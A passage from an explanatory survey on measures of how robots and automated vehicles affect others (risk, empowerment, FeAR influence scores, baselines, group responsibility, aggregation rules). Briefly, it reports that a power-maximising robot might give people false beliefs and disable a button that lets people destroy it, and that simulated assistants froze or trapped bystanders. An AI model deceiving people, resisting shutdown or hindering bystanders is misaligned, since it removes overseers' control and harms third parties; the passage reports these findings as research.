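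The collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and raised the risk to the automated vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall risk. It put the automated vehicle in considerably more danger than the collective planner did, without consistently making others much safer.

The collective planner lost little travel efficiency. At the T-junctions, it covered about 1% less distance on average than the egoistic planner, whereas the altruistic planner covered 11% less when other drivers were very uncertain. The collective planner also adapted to how predictable it was. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them when uncertainty was moderate or high.

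These results show that the choice of perspective changes what a planner does, but they are weaker evidence about real traffic. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the automated vehicle, so nobody braked for it or took advantage of its caution. The study also left out collisions between other road users, so if the automated vehicle brakes and causes two cars behind it to collide, that collision adds nothing to any of the three scores.

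Multiplying probability by severity also gives results that many people would reject. Beckers and colleagues describe a manufacturer choosing how fast its driverless cars should go. Driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. They set the utility of a quick, safe trip at 1, a slower safe trip at 0.9 and a fatal crash at minus one million. The expected utility is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but most people prefer the speed limit even after hearing the figures, because they treat this familiar risk as zero. People may also exaggerate an unfamiliar risk, as many Americans did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when they drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths. A designer can adjust the probabilities to match people's attitudes, but the planner would then reproduce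 their mistakes.

### Power over the future

The measures so far mostly don't account for what a person will be able to do later. A robot that parks in front of a lift cuts a wheelchair user off from the rest of the building, but it may not endanger them or remove many of their moves in the next two seconds.

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions affect where things end up. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between a person's actions over the next few steps and the state of the world at the end of them:

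E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much we learn about one thing by knowing another. If a person is equally likely to choose any of four actions, and each reliably leads to a different place, their empowerment is 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If someone has locked the door and all four actions end in the same place, their empowerment is 0. The original definition takes the highest value the person could reach by any pattern of behaviour, while Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment from the person's actual behaviour.

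The logarithm gives more weight to people with few options. Suppose that in the invented corridor each person's options are equally likely and lead to different places. Swerving then takes Ben from four options to two, a loss of 1 bit, and Ana from 20 to 30, a gain of 0.58 bits. The two changes have the same size in FeAR.

Some researchers have proposed that AI assistants should aim to increase their users' empowerment, because an assistant can do this without knowing what its user wants. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects a bystander. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table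 shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than under random actions, in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

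Training never rewarded the assistant for hindering the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The 96% figure comes from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants trained to empower the user already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

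More capable assistants were sometimes better for the bystander. Among those trained to empower the user, the rate at which the bystander lost power fell from 56% to 31% when the assistants could move boxes from anywhere, possibly because they had more ways to help without getting in the way. These rates don't measure how much power the bystander lost. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident.

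Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result, and the researchers point out that there is no objectively correct way to weight the user against the bystander.

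*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that counts goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. For every goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get X, which is roughly the number of goals the person can reach. The person's power is log₂ X bits. Squaring favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, but someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has an X of 4 × (½)² = 1.

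The measure also allows for human error. An assistant that maximised empowerment as originally defined would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot would offer fewer, because people choose less reliably from a long list. With squared probabilities, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. This gives about six options for β = 2 and nineteen for β = 3.

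The robot tries to minimize the sum of 1/X across everyone at each moment, which gives the most weight to those with the least power. The table applies this rule to the invented corridor, treating each option as a goal that the person can reach with certainty.

| Robot's action | Ana | Ben | Chi | Sum of 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1/20 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 0.40 |
| Swerve | 1/30 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.62 |
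| Slow down | 1/21 | 1/4 | 1/11 | 0.39 |
| Speed up | 1/12 | 1/7 | 1/10 | 0.33 |

Speeding up is best because it frees Ben, and swerving is worse than keeping going. Adding up the FeAR scores would also rank speeding up first, but it would put swerving (−0.20) ahead of keeping going (0).

Heitzig and Potham chose this rule partly to protect a person's last choice. If someone goes from two options to one, the sum rises by ½. Giving another person who has two options any number of extra ones reduces it by at most ½, so that person's gain can never make up for the loss. This protection has a limit. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that it holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with two options each, where the constant ξ sets how strongly the rule favours those with least power. In the 2025 version ξ is 1, so large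 enough gains to two such people could justify taking away a third person's last choice. If ξ were 3, gains to as many as seven such people could not justify it.

The 2026 paper derives the rule from explicit assumptions about fairness. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should improve the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the group should change nothing. Someone who rejects these assumptions has little reason to accept the rule. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that its aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

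There is little evidence so far about how such a robot would treat several people. The 2025 experiment placed a robot in a small grid with only one simulated human, who was behind a locked door, so it could not test the rule for aggregating across people. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham expect some unwelcome behaviour. A robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate, and it would often disable a button that let people destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help.

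### What a planner may know about people

The choice between these measures depends partly on what a designer can find out.

| Measure | What the designer has to supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | The moves open to each person and a test of which are feasible | The value of each option and the severity of a collision |
| Harm | A causal model, each person's utility for each outcome, and a default | Improvements beyond the default |
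| Risk | The probability and severity of each harmful event for each person | Delay and lost freedom when nobody is in danger |
| Power | A model of how people behave and how the scene develops, and for Heitzig and Potham's measure a list of possible goals | What people actually want, and pain that does not limit what they can do |

Measures that better reflect what each person stands to lose require more information about individuals, some of it sensitive. A planner can hardly estimate the severity of a harm without considering physical vulnerability. A cyclist has no bodywork or airbag, so the same impact does more damage to a cyclist than to a driver. The planner can tell this from the type of road user, without knowing anything about the person's identity.

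Designers are usually not supposed to consider age or gender. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving stated in 2017 that software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. One reason is that using such traits can easily lead to judgements about whose life is worth more. A ban on using age prevents a designer from sacrificing older pedestrians because they have fewer years left to live, but also from protecting them because they are more likely to die from a given impact.

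A ban may lead the planner to underestimate the risk to frail people. A severity model for an average adult will underestimate the harm to an 85-year-old, so the planner will leave that person too little room. The planner could use a cautious estimate for all pedestrians, though this would make the robot slower. It could also use visible signs, such as crutches or a slow walk, to predict how someone can move. Using these signs is easier to defend in everyday driving than in an unavoidable crash, because it usually means leaving more room for one person without choosing a victim.

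It helps to separate predicting what will happen to a person from deciding how much it counts. Crutches matter to the prediction because they limit how quickly a person can step aside, but they don't make that person's injury more or less important than the same injury to someone else. Heitzig and Potham's rule keeps the two separate. Its total depends on how much power people have and not on who they are, but the estimate of each person's power can reflect their abilities.

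Leaving age and gender out of the software does not guarantee equal treatment. A model may learn to infer them from height, clothing or gait, and a rule that never mentions a group can still put most of the burden on it. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, and adding a penalty if the average harm to any of these groups is too far above the overall average. Checking this requires knowing who belongs to each group, so a company may need to record age and gender when it tests a planner, even if the planner must not use them.

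## Choosing the action to compare against

An influence score compares the ego agent's action with a baseline action it could have taken instead, so the score depends as much on the baseline as on the action. Under FeAR, the baseline action itself always scores zero, even if it leaves somebody with no safe move, because the two counts of options being compared are the same.

In their 2023 paper, George and colleagues treat the baseline action as a mandate, so an agent that follows it bears no responsibility for the effects on others. They require that nobody would collide if everyone followed their baseline actions, and they assume that everyone knows what those actions are. In 2025, George and colleagues described several ways to understand the baseline. A lawyer might see it as an action nobody can blame the agent for, a psychologist as the quick, intuitive action, and an engineer as the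 machine's fail-safe. Ideally these would be the same action, but often they aren't. For example, a delivery robot's fail-safe is usually to stop, but the people behind it may expect it to keep moving.

Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding how much restriction people must accept before any counts against the agent. This is an ethical judgement, made before anything is measured. In the invented corridor example, keeping going is the robot's baseline, so it scores 0 towards Ben. If the building's managers instead required robots to get past anyone next to a wall as quickly as possible, the baseline would be speeding up, which leaves Ben seven options. Keeping going, which leaves him four, would then score (7 − 4) / 7 = +0.43, although it affects Ben exactly as before.

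### Candidate baselines

The table lists five possible baselines and the behaviour that each one excuses.

| Baseline | What an agent can do and still score zero | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Stop anywhere, including in a doorway | Fast lanes and busy corridors |
| Constant velocity | Carry on towards someone without slowing down | Places where people expect others to make room |
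| Social-force model | Avoid people only as much as the model's pedestrians do | Roads with formal rules of priority |
| Traffic rules | Insist on its right of way | Places with no such rules, such as a lobby |
| RSS "proper response" | Do what the rule prescribes and nothing more | Traffic in which some people don't know the rule or can't carry it out |

The first two norms can lead to opposite judgments of the same move. In 2023, George and colleagues used three different norms to recalculate their example of two agents on a single lane. Both agents step one cell right, so the left-hand agent moves towards the other and the right-hand agent moves away.

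| Baseline for both agents | Score of the left-hand agent | Score of the right-hand agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | (6 − 5) / 6 = +0.17 | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 |
| Move one cell right | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 |
| Move two cells right | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5) / 6 = +0.17 |

If the norm is to stay put, the left-hand agent's step crowds the agent in front. If the norm is to move two cells, the same step counts as hanging back, and the right-hand agent is holding up traffic.

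A social-force model simulates pedestrians as if one force pulled them towards their lane or goal and another pushed them away from other people. With this model as the baseline, making room is normal and walking straight on counts as assertive. George and colleagues used this baseline for their crowded crossing with eight agents. The model doesn't guarantee that pedestrians avoid collisions, so a designer has to check for collisions in each scene.

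The baseline can account for traffic rules by giving some cars priority. At an intersection, for example, it could have cars on one road wait while cars on the other drive through. A car with priority could then cross with a score of zero, however little room it left for anyone else.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more detailed set of driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company. They thought test driving could never show that a car was safe enough, because showing that it causes fewer than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore wrote a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and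 can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each RSS rule covers one driving scenario and consists of a safety condition and a proper response. If the condition holds when the vehicle begins the response, the vehicle stays safe and behaves responsibly. RSS also limits, for example, how hard a vehicle may brake, so that a vehicle following at the minimum safe distance has time to react. The proof of safety assumes that the other vehicles behave responsibly too.

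RSS contains social judgements as well as physics. Its rules permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to avoid driving so defensively that it would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and they left the values of some parameters to be worked out with regulators.

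Under RSS, a driver who departs from the proper response is responsible for any collision that follows, even if the departure helped somebody. George and colleagues suggest using the proper response as the baseline for FeAR instead. A driver who gives others more room than the rule requires would then get a negative score. This is an improvement, but a human driver who has never heard of the rule, and so fails to carry out a manoeuvre designed for automated vehicles, could still score as assertive.

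### When the norm is to yield left

In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues show how much the choice of norm can change the verdict in continuous movement. One agent is heading towards a pair coming the other way. To make room, the single agent slows down, one of the pair steps to the right and the other steps to the left. The researchers scored these movements against two norms, one that everyone more or less holds their course and another that everyone moves to their own left.

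| Influence | Norm: hold course | Norm: yield left |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent on the one who steps right | Courteous | Courteous |
| Single agent on the one who steps left | Courteous | Assertive |
| The one who steps right on the single agent | Courteous | Assertive |
| The one who steps left on the single agent | Courteous | Assertive |

Three of the four signs change, although each agent does the same thing in both columns. The agent that steps right takes space that the single agent would have had if both agents in the pair had gone left. The agent that steps left also counts as assertive, because it doesn't go as far left as the norm requires. A visitor from a country where people pass on the other side could therefore try to get out of the way and still be scored as assertive.

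Baseline actions that are safe when everyone takes them may not be safe when only one agent does. In the same example, when all three agents do yield left and the norm is to hold course, the single agent scores as assertive towards one member of the pair. FeAR replaces only the single agent's action, so in the imagined alternative that agent goes straight on and runs into the other member, who stops there and takes up less of the first member's space. The single agent therefore gets a worse score because it avoided a crash.

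A designer can guard against both problems by calculating the scores against every baseline that people there might reasonably expect. If the sign of an action's score changes between baselines, the score reflects a disagreement about norms, and a person should settle that disagreement before the planner relies on the score.

### The dispute over defaults in medicine

Researchers who define harm have also disagreed about which action to compare against, in the case of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, and find that the safer one harms 0% of patients and the riskier one 10%. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, and get 16% and 20%.

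Beckers and colleagues object that, if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor aiming to minimise harm would then prefer treating nobody to giving the riskier treatment, even though half the patients would die without treatment and a fifth would die with it.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that they don't claim it is harmless or morally preferable. The right default depends on the question. If a doctor has a duty to give the safer treatment but does nothing, we ask how much worse off the patient is than with that treatment. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the natural default is no treatment, so they have failed to help but have not caused harm.

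The next table uses their formula to show the share of patients harmed for each possible default. It keeps their assumption that a patient's responses to the disease and to the two treatments are independent.

| Default | No treatment | Safer treatment | Riskier treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Safer treatment | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Riskier treatment | 40% | 16% | 0% |

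Whichever option is the default counts as harmless, just as an agent's baseline action scores zero under FeAR. If the riskier treatment is the default, it even looks better than the safer one. But under the approach of Beckers and colleagues, doing nothing would harm the 46% of patients who die untreated but whom at least one of the treatments would have saved.

The objection is weaker against the decision rule that Richens and colleagues propose, which maximises expected utility minus λ times the harm. With survival worth 1, no treatment scores 0.5 and the riskier treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The rule selects treating nobody only if λ is above 3, which means weighting causing harm much more heavily than saving lives. The objection applies in full to a planner that only minimises harm, including one that only minimises influence.

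If a robot's action is compared with all the alternatives, the robot could be blamed for every accident that it might have prevented by standing somewhere else. Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Alice had no obligation to give her clubs away and didn't know about Eve's plan, but Richens and colleagues argue that Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm still implies that she harmed Bob.

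Beckers and colleagues also have to choose a default, because their definition requires a normal level of wellbeing. They describe a patient who can either take a medicine or have an operation. The medicine keeps the patient stable, which is worth 0.5. The operation restores full health, which is worth 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation causes an expected harm of p, so the operation is better. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the operation causes an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine is better.

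This could matter for robots too. If people in a building get used to stepping aside for delivery robots, a default based on what they are used to would fall. The measured harm would then fall too, making the robots look more considerate even though their behavior hadn't changed.

### Robots that stand still

A robot whose baseline is to stand still is in the same position as the doctor who treats nobody, because it can bring its influence score to zero anywhere by never moving. Suppose the robot in the invented corridor could also stop beside Ben, which would leave him three options. Stopping would score (4 − 3) / 4 = +0.25 towards him if the baseline were to keep going, but 0 if the baseline were to stop.

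People have to deal with stationary robots too. *Walking with Robots* (2026), an analysis of videos of robots in places such as airports, describes a robot that stopped in the path of some pedestrians. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. They couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass or about to set off again, and they had to split up and walk around it.

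Engineers call a related fault the freezing-robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) explains that it occurs when a robot's collision-avoidance system finds that every possible velocity might lead to a collision, so the robot halts or moves back and forth indefinitely. One cause is uncertainty about where pedestrians will be. A cautious planner allows a wide area for each pedestrian, and in a crowd these areas merge and leave no way through.

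*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot could predict everyone's path perfectly and still freeze if its planner had no model of how people and robots cooperate. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot until it moves forward and people make room, so a planner that leaves this out will wait indefinitely.

A designer's choice of costs can have a similar effect. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) assigns a high cost to places where it expects pedestrians to be. It had no collisions in 300 trials, but the costs sometimes favoured paths with hardly any forward movement, so the robot waited for the area to clear. The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, in which the robot has no collision-free path, and notes that a designer can reduce the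 waiting by changing the costs. A penalty for restricting people is also a cost, so it could make a robot wait even when it has a collision-free path.

Recent systems still get stuck. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) reports that FlowPilot, a navigation system for sidewalk robots, generally behaves well around pedestrians but sometimes stops repeatedly in narrow passages. At a crossing, it stayed stopped as long as a pedestrian was nearby and didn't try a safe alternative, such as edging forward to see better. A human had to resolve the deadlock.

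If a robot's influence on people is measured against standing still, a frozen robot gets a perfect score of zero. The score therefore doesn't detect these failures, although the baseline doesn't cause them. With a constant-velocity baseline, the frozen robot would no longer score zero, but a robot that never slows down would. Before adopting a baseline, a designer can look for the behavior that would annoy people most while still scoring zero, and decide whether it would be acceptable.

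### Predicting what others will do

A planner that mispredicts what others will do can get its scores considerably wrong. At the simulated intersection in their 2023 paper, George and colleagues found that an agent driving across scores 0.6 towards the middle agent if the agent behind arrives at top speed, but 0.4 if the agent behind comes more slowly. A planner that mistook the slower approach for top speed would overstate the crossing agent's score by half.

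Errors of this kind change only the scores of the alternatives, because the baseline action scores zero whatever the planner predicts. A planner that is cautious about uncertain scores will therefore tend to choose the baseline. If the baseline is to stop, poor predictions make the robot stop too often.

FeAR also keeps everyone else's actions the same in the imagined alternative, although people react to one another. Suppose a robot swerves and a cyclist pulls out to avoid it, leaving a pedestrian with less room. FeAR compares this with a case where the robot stays on its normal course but the cyclist still pulls out. The robot's score therefore leaves out some of the room that the pedestrian lost because of the robot.

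A planner that allowed for such reactions would need to know how much each person will do to avoid a collision. ORCA, an established collision-avoidance method, assumes that each agent does half of the work of avoiding it. *TASC* (2026) notes that real pedestrians don't reliably do their half, and that ORCA fails when they don't.

### Learning the norm from traffic

Researchers can instead try to learn from recordings how people share the work of avoiding each other. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It defines responsibility as how far an agent is willing to depart from its preferred action to keep everyone safe. As with Wenzel and Probst's metric, and unlike FeAR, the responsible agent is the one that makes room.

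The method assumes a desired action for each agent, such as driving at a certain speed. If these actions would be unsafe together, it finds the safe set of actions that minimises, with some small extra terms left out:

Σ γᵢ × (actual action of agent i − desired action of agent i)²

The weight γᵢ sets how heavily the sum penalizes changes to agent i's plans, so an agent with a high weight has little responsibility. Suppose two drivers with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have to slow down by a combined 1 m/s² to avoid a collision. The sum is smallest when the driver with the weight of 0.8 slows down by 0.2 m/s² and the other by 0.8 m/s².

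Nobody can observe these weights, so the researchers infer them with a neural network. The network takes the last few seconds of traffic as input and outputs weights, the formula converts the weights into actions, and training adjusts the network until the actions match what the drivers did. The network outputs a range of possible weights because the same situation can have more than one outcome. In a test with artificial data, two agents met in a corridor, and either one was equally likely to do most of the avoiding. The method recovered both possibilities.

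The researchers then used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection, which gave about 30,000 data points. They assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 metres per second. They had no true weights to check against, so they measured how well the method predicted the cars' paths over the next second. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was off by more than a metre at any point.

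| Method | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assume all drivers do what they want | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Learned responsibility, five versions | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Predict actions directly, without responsibility | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

The learned weights predict movement much better than assuming that nobody gives way, but worse than a network that doesn't use them. Their advantage is that people can interpret them. In one case, a car was waiting at the intersection when another arrived, and the model assigned the later car a growing share of the responsibility as it approached. This fits the usual right-of-way rule, though the researchers picked the case and judged the result by their own intuition.

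Two of the five versions learned to give every car the same weight in every situation. Most cars in the recordings drove at a constant speed, so a model could do well without learning who gives way to whom. Remy and colleagues plan to use more scenes and include pedestrians and cyclists.

The main objection to using such weights as a norm is that common behaviour need not be right, and more data would not answer it. If drivers at a junction regularly force cyclists to brake, a model trained on that junction will learn to assign cyclists most of the responsibility for avoiding collisions. A planner with that baseline could cut in front of a cyclist and score zero. George and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that these methods reflect how people currently behave, while automated vehicles have different abilities and may need a new ethics of transport.

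The learned weights are more useful for prediction. A robot needs to predict that drivers at a particular junction won't give way to cyclists, even if they should. The designer can predict the joint action from what people usually do, and choose the baseline separately, based on what people are entitled to expect.

### When two agents block the same moves

So far, the calculation has replaced one agent's action with its baseline. This fails under overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough alone. In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues place a stationary agent between two others that both accelerate towards it. The stationary agent has no safe move left, but each of the others scores 0 towards it, because if either held back, the other would still hit it. We can tell that they have trapped it only from its self-score, which is also 0.

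In 2026, George and colleagues addressed this with group FeAR, which uses the same formula but replaces the actions of all the group's members with their baselines at once. Suppose two robots, A and B, are near Ben in the invented corridor, and he has four options if both take their baseline actions. The table gives the scores towards him in two situations.

| Situation | Robot A | Robot B | Both as a group |
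|---|---|---|---|
| Both block the same two moves | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 | (4 − 2) / 4 = +0.50 |
| A blocks two moves, and B blocks one of the same two | (3 − 2) / 3 = +0.33 | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 | (4 − 2) / 4 = +0.50 |

In the top row, the robots have a *coupled* influence on Ben: each scores zero alone, but together they restrict him. In the bottom row, A has a *solo* influence because it restricts Ben by itself. B has a *mediated* influence, which appears only once A is in the group. There is also a mixed type, in which a coupled group's influence appears only when some other agent is included.

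Including everyone nearby in the group would avoid missing anyone, but it would also hold people responsible who had contributed nothing. The researchers therefore look for the smallest groups that make a difference, and sort them into tiers. For each affected person, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It leaves out every agent whose individual score towards the person is negative.
2. It tests the remaining agents one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. If an agent or a group has a positive score, its members go into the top tier and drop out of the later tests.
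3. It adds everyone in the top tier to each group it tests from then on, and looks for agents that raise the score further. These form the next tier.
4. It continues until nobody left makes a difference.

In one example, individual FeAR found a single agent that was assertive towards the affected agent. The algorithm found six, in three tiers. The top tier contained that agent and a coupled pair, the middle tier one agent with a mediated influence, and the bottom tier another pair. Leaving out courteous agents at the start saves time, but the algorithm then can't detect an agent that makes room when considered alone but helps to block someone as part of a group.

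In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. Individual FeAR scores the robot as assertive towards only three pedestrians. The robot scores zero towards two of the people it hits because other pedestrians were also blocking the same moves. With group FeAR, the robot is assertive towards all seven.

The researchers also ran three sets of simulations, each with 250 cases of eight agents at an intersection. In the first set, the agents started in random places and crossed aggressively. In the second, they all started on the left and crossed gently to the right. In the third, they started on the left and moved at random. The group method found the most additional assertive agents in the aggressive crossings and the fewest in the random ones. It generally found fewer when the other agents were further away. Individual scores are therefore least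 reliable in tight, pushy crowds, where they matter most for planning. Because the agents didn't adapt to each other, the simulations don't show how often this happens among real people.

To check the tiers, George and colleagues compared them with Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among a group. An agent's Shapley value is the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. When both robots block the same two of Ben's moves, each gets half of the 0.50. In the scene with the robot and the seven pedestrians, the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. The researchers suggest using the tiers to identify the agents involved and Shapley values to divide any penalty among them.

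The 2026 paper's definition of the measure has a misprint in the function that keeps individual scores between −1 and 1. The printed form, min(−1, max(x, 1)), equals −1 for every x. Implementations should use max(−1, min(x, 1)), which matches the definition in the earlier papers.

### A fleet in which each robot minimises its own influence

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, since the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought both still act wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He took the group that does the harm to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all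 acting differently. The tiering algorithm also searches for the smallest groups, but it measures only causal contribution, not wrongdoing.

Parfit's point applies to a fleet of robots. Suppose robots A and B both plan to block the same two of Ben's moves, and each correctly predicts what the other will do. Each calculates that its influence on Ben is zero, because changing its plan would not give him any more room. Both go ahead, and Ben loses half his options. If each had predicted that the other would stay clear, blocking would have scored +0.50 and both would have stayed clear. Both outcomes are stable, and the individual scores don't lead the robots to the better one. A third robot could join the first two without raising anyone's score, so the rule gives robots no reason to avoid places that other robots already obstruct.

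George and colleagues propose that agents that can communicate should choose their actions together and minimise the group's score. This would work in the corridor, because the pair would score +0.50 for blocking Ben and 0 for staying clear. Choosing jointly takes much more computation, because with 17 moves each, three robots have 4,913 joint actions to compare and eight have almost seven billion. It also requires robots from different companies to share their plans. Where agents can't coordinate, George and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings, for instance with lanes, barriers or roundabouts, so that fewer agents restrict the same person at once.

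A group score still depends on the baseline. In the 2026 paper, every agent's baseline is to stay still. So a fleet of robots that had parked across an exit and stayed there would score zero for its effect on the people inside, whether the designer assessed the robots one at a time or all together.

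## Combining the effects on several people into one score

Once the designer has chosen a measure and a baseline, the planner has a score for each person under every candidate action. These scores usually conflict. In the invented corridor example, swerving is the best action for Ana and Chi but the worst for Ben, who would do best if the robot sped up. To rank the actions, the planner needs an aggregation rule, which combines each action's scores into one. Two reasonable rules can rank the same actions in opposite orders.

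### One scene and several best actions

George and colleagues showed this in 2025 with their simulated crossing of eight agents. Using the ego agent's scores towards the seven others, they searched its grid of possible accelerations for the best action under several rules:

- The mean of the seven scores. Minimising it weighs the advantages to some agents against the disadvantages to others.
- The maximum, which is the score of the agent that loses most. Minimising it keeps the heaviest restriction as light as possible.
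- The minimum, which is the score of the agent that gains most. Minimising it makes the ego agent as courteous as it can be to one agent, whatever happens to the rest.
- The number of agents that the action helps or hinders, regardless of how much.

The researchers present these rules, which led to vastly different actions, as options and do not argue for any of them.

We can't tell from a single scene how often the rules lead to different choices. They can't differ much when the action affects only one person, because the mean, maximum and minimum are then the same number. Conflicts are more likely in crowds, where an action often helps some people and hinders others.

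The mean and the sum rank actions the same way if every action affects the same group of people, but their rankings can differ when a robot chooses between routes that affect different numbers of people. Suppose a quiet route would restrict two people by 0.3 each, and a busy route would restrict ten people by 0.1 each. A planner that minimised the sum would choose the quiet route (0.6 against 1.0), but one that minimised the mean would choose the busy route (0.1 against 0.3).

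### The corridor under seven rules

The next table applies these rules and a few others to the invented corridor. Lower values are better in the rows based on FeAR scores, and higher values are better in the two rows that count options.

| Rule | Keep going | Swerve | Slow down | Speed up | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 | Speed up |
| Largest score (minimax loss) | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.40 | Keep going or slow down |
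| Smallest score | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.75 | Speed up |
| Sum of the scores, ignoring signs | 0 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.15 | Keep going |
| People helped / hindered | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | Slow down |
| Total number of options | 34 | 44 | 36 | 29 | Swerve |
| Smallest number of options anyone has | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Speed up |

Each of the four actions is the best choice under at least one rule. Speeding up has the highest sum of scores but leaves people the fewest options in total, because FeAR divides each change by the number of options the person had under the baseline. Gaining or losing one option changes Ben's score by 0.25, Chi's by 0.10 and Ana's by 0.05. A designer who adds the scores without weights therefore counts each of Ben's options five times as much as each of Ana's.

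Suppose the designer gives Ana a weight of five, perhaps because four colleagues are walking with her and the robot affects them all alike. Each of her options then counts as much as one of Ben's, and swerving has the lowest sum:

5 × (−0.50) + 0.50 − 0.20 = −2.2

The sum for speeding up rises to +1.25. A smaller weight would also change the result. Swerving scores higher than speeding up once Ana's weight passes about 1.17, so a designer who rated her stake just a fifth higher than the others' would send the robot towards Ben instead of past him.

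The choice of baseline has a similar effect on the sum. If speeding up were the baseline, it would score 0 in total, keeping going −0.24, slowing down −0.42 and swerving −0.49. Speeding up would go from the best action to the worst. Ben's baseline would be seven options instead of four, so his losses would look smaller. Ana's would be 12 instead of 20, so her gains would look larger. The two rows of the table that count options would stay the same, because they don't use a baseline.

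Keeping going and slowing down both have a largest loss of 0, so they tie under minimax loss. A common tie-break is to compare the next-largest loss. This is 0 if the robot keeps going and −0.05 if it slows down, so the tie-break selects slowing down. Without a tie-break, a planner might choose to keep going, even though slowing down would give Ana and Chi more room without making Ben worse off.

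### Whether gains may cancel losses

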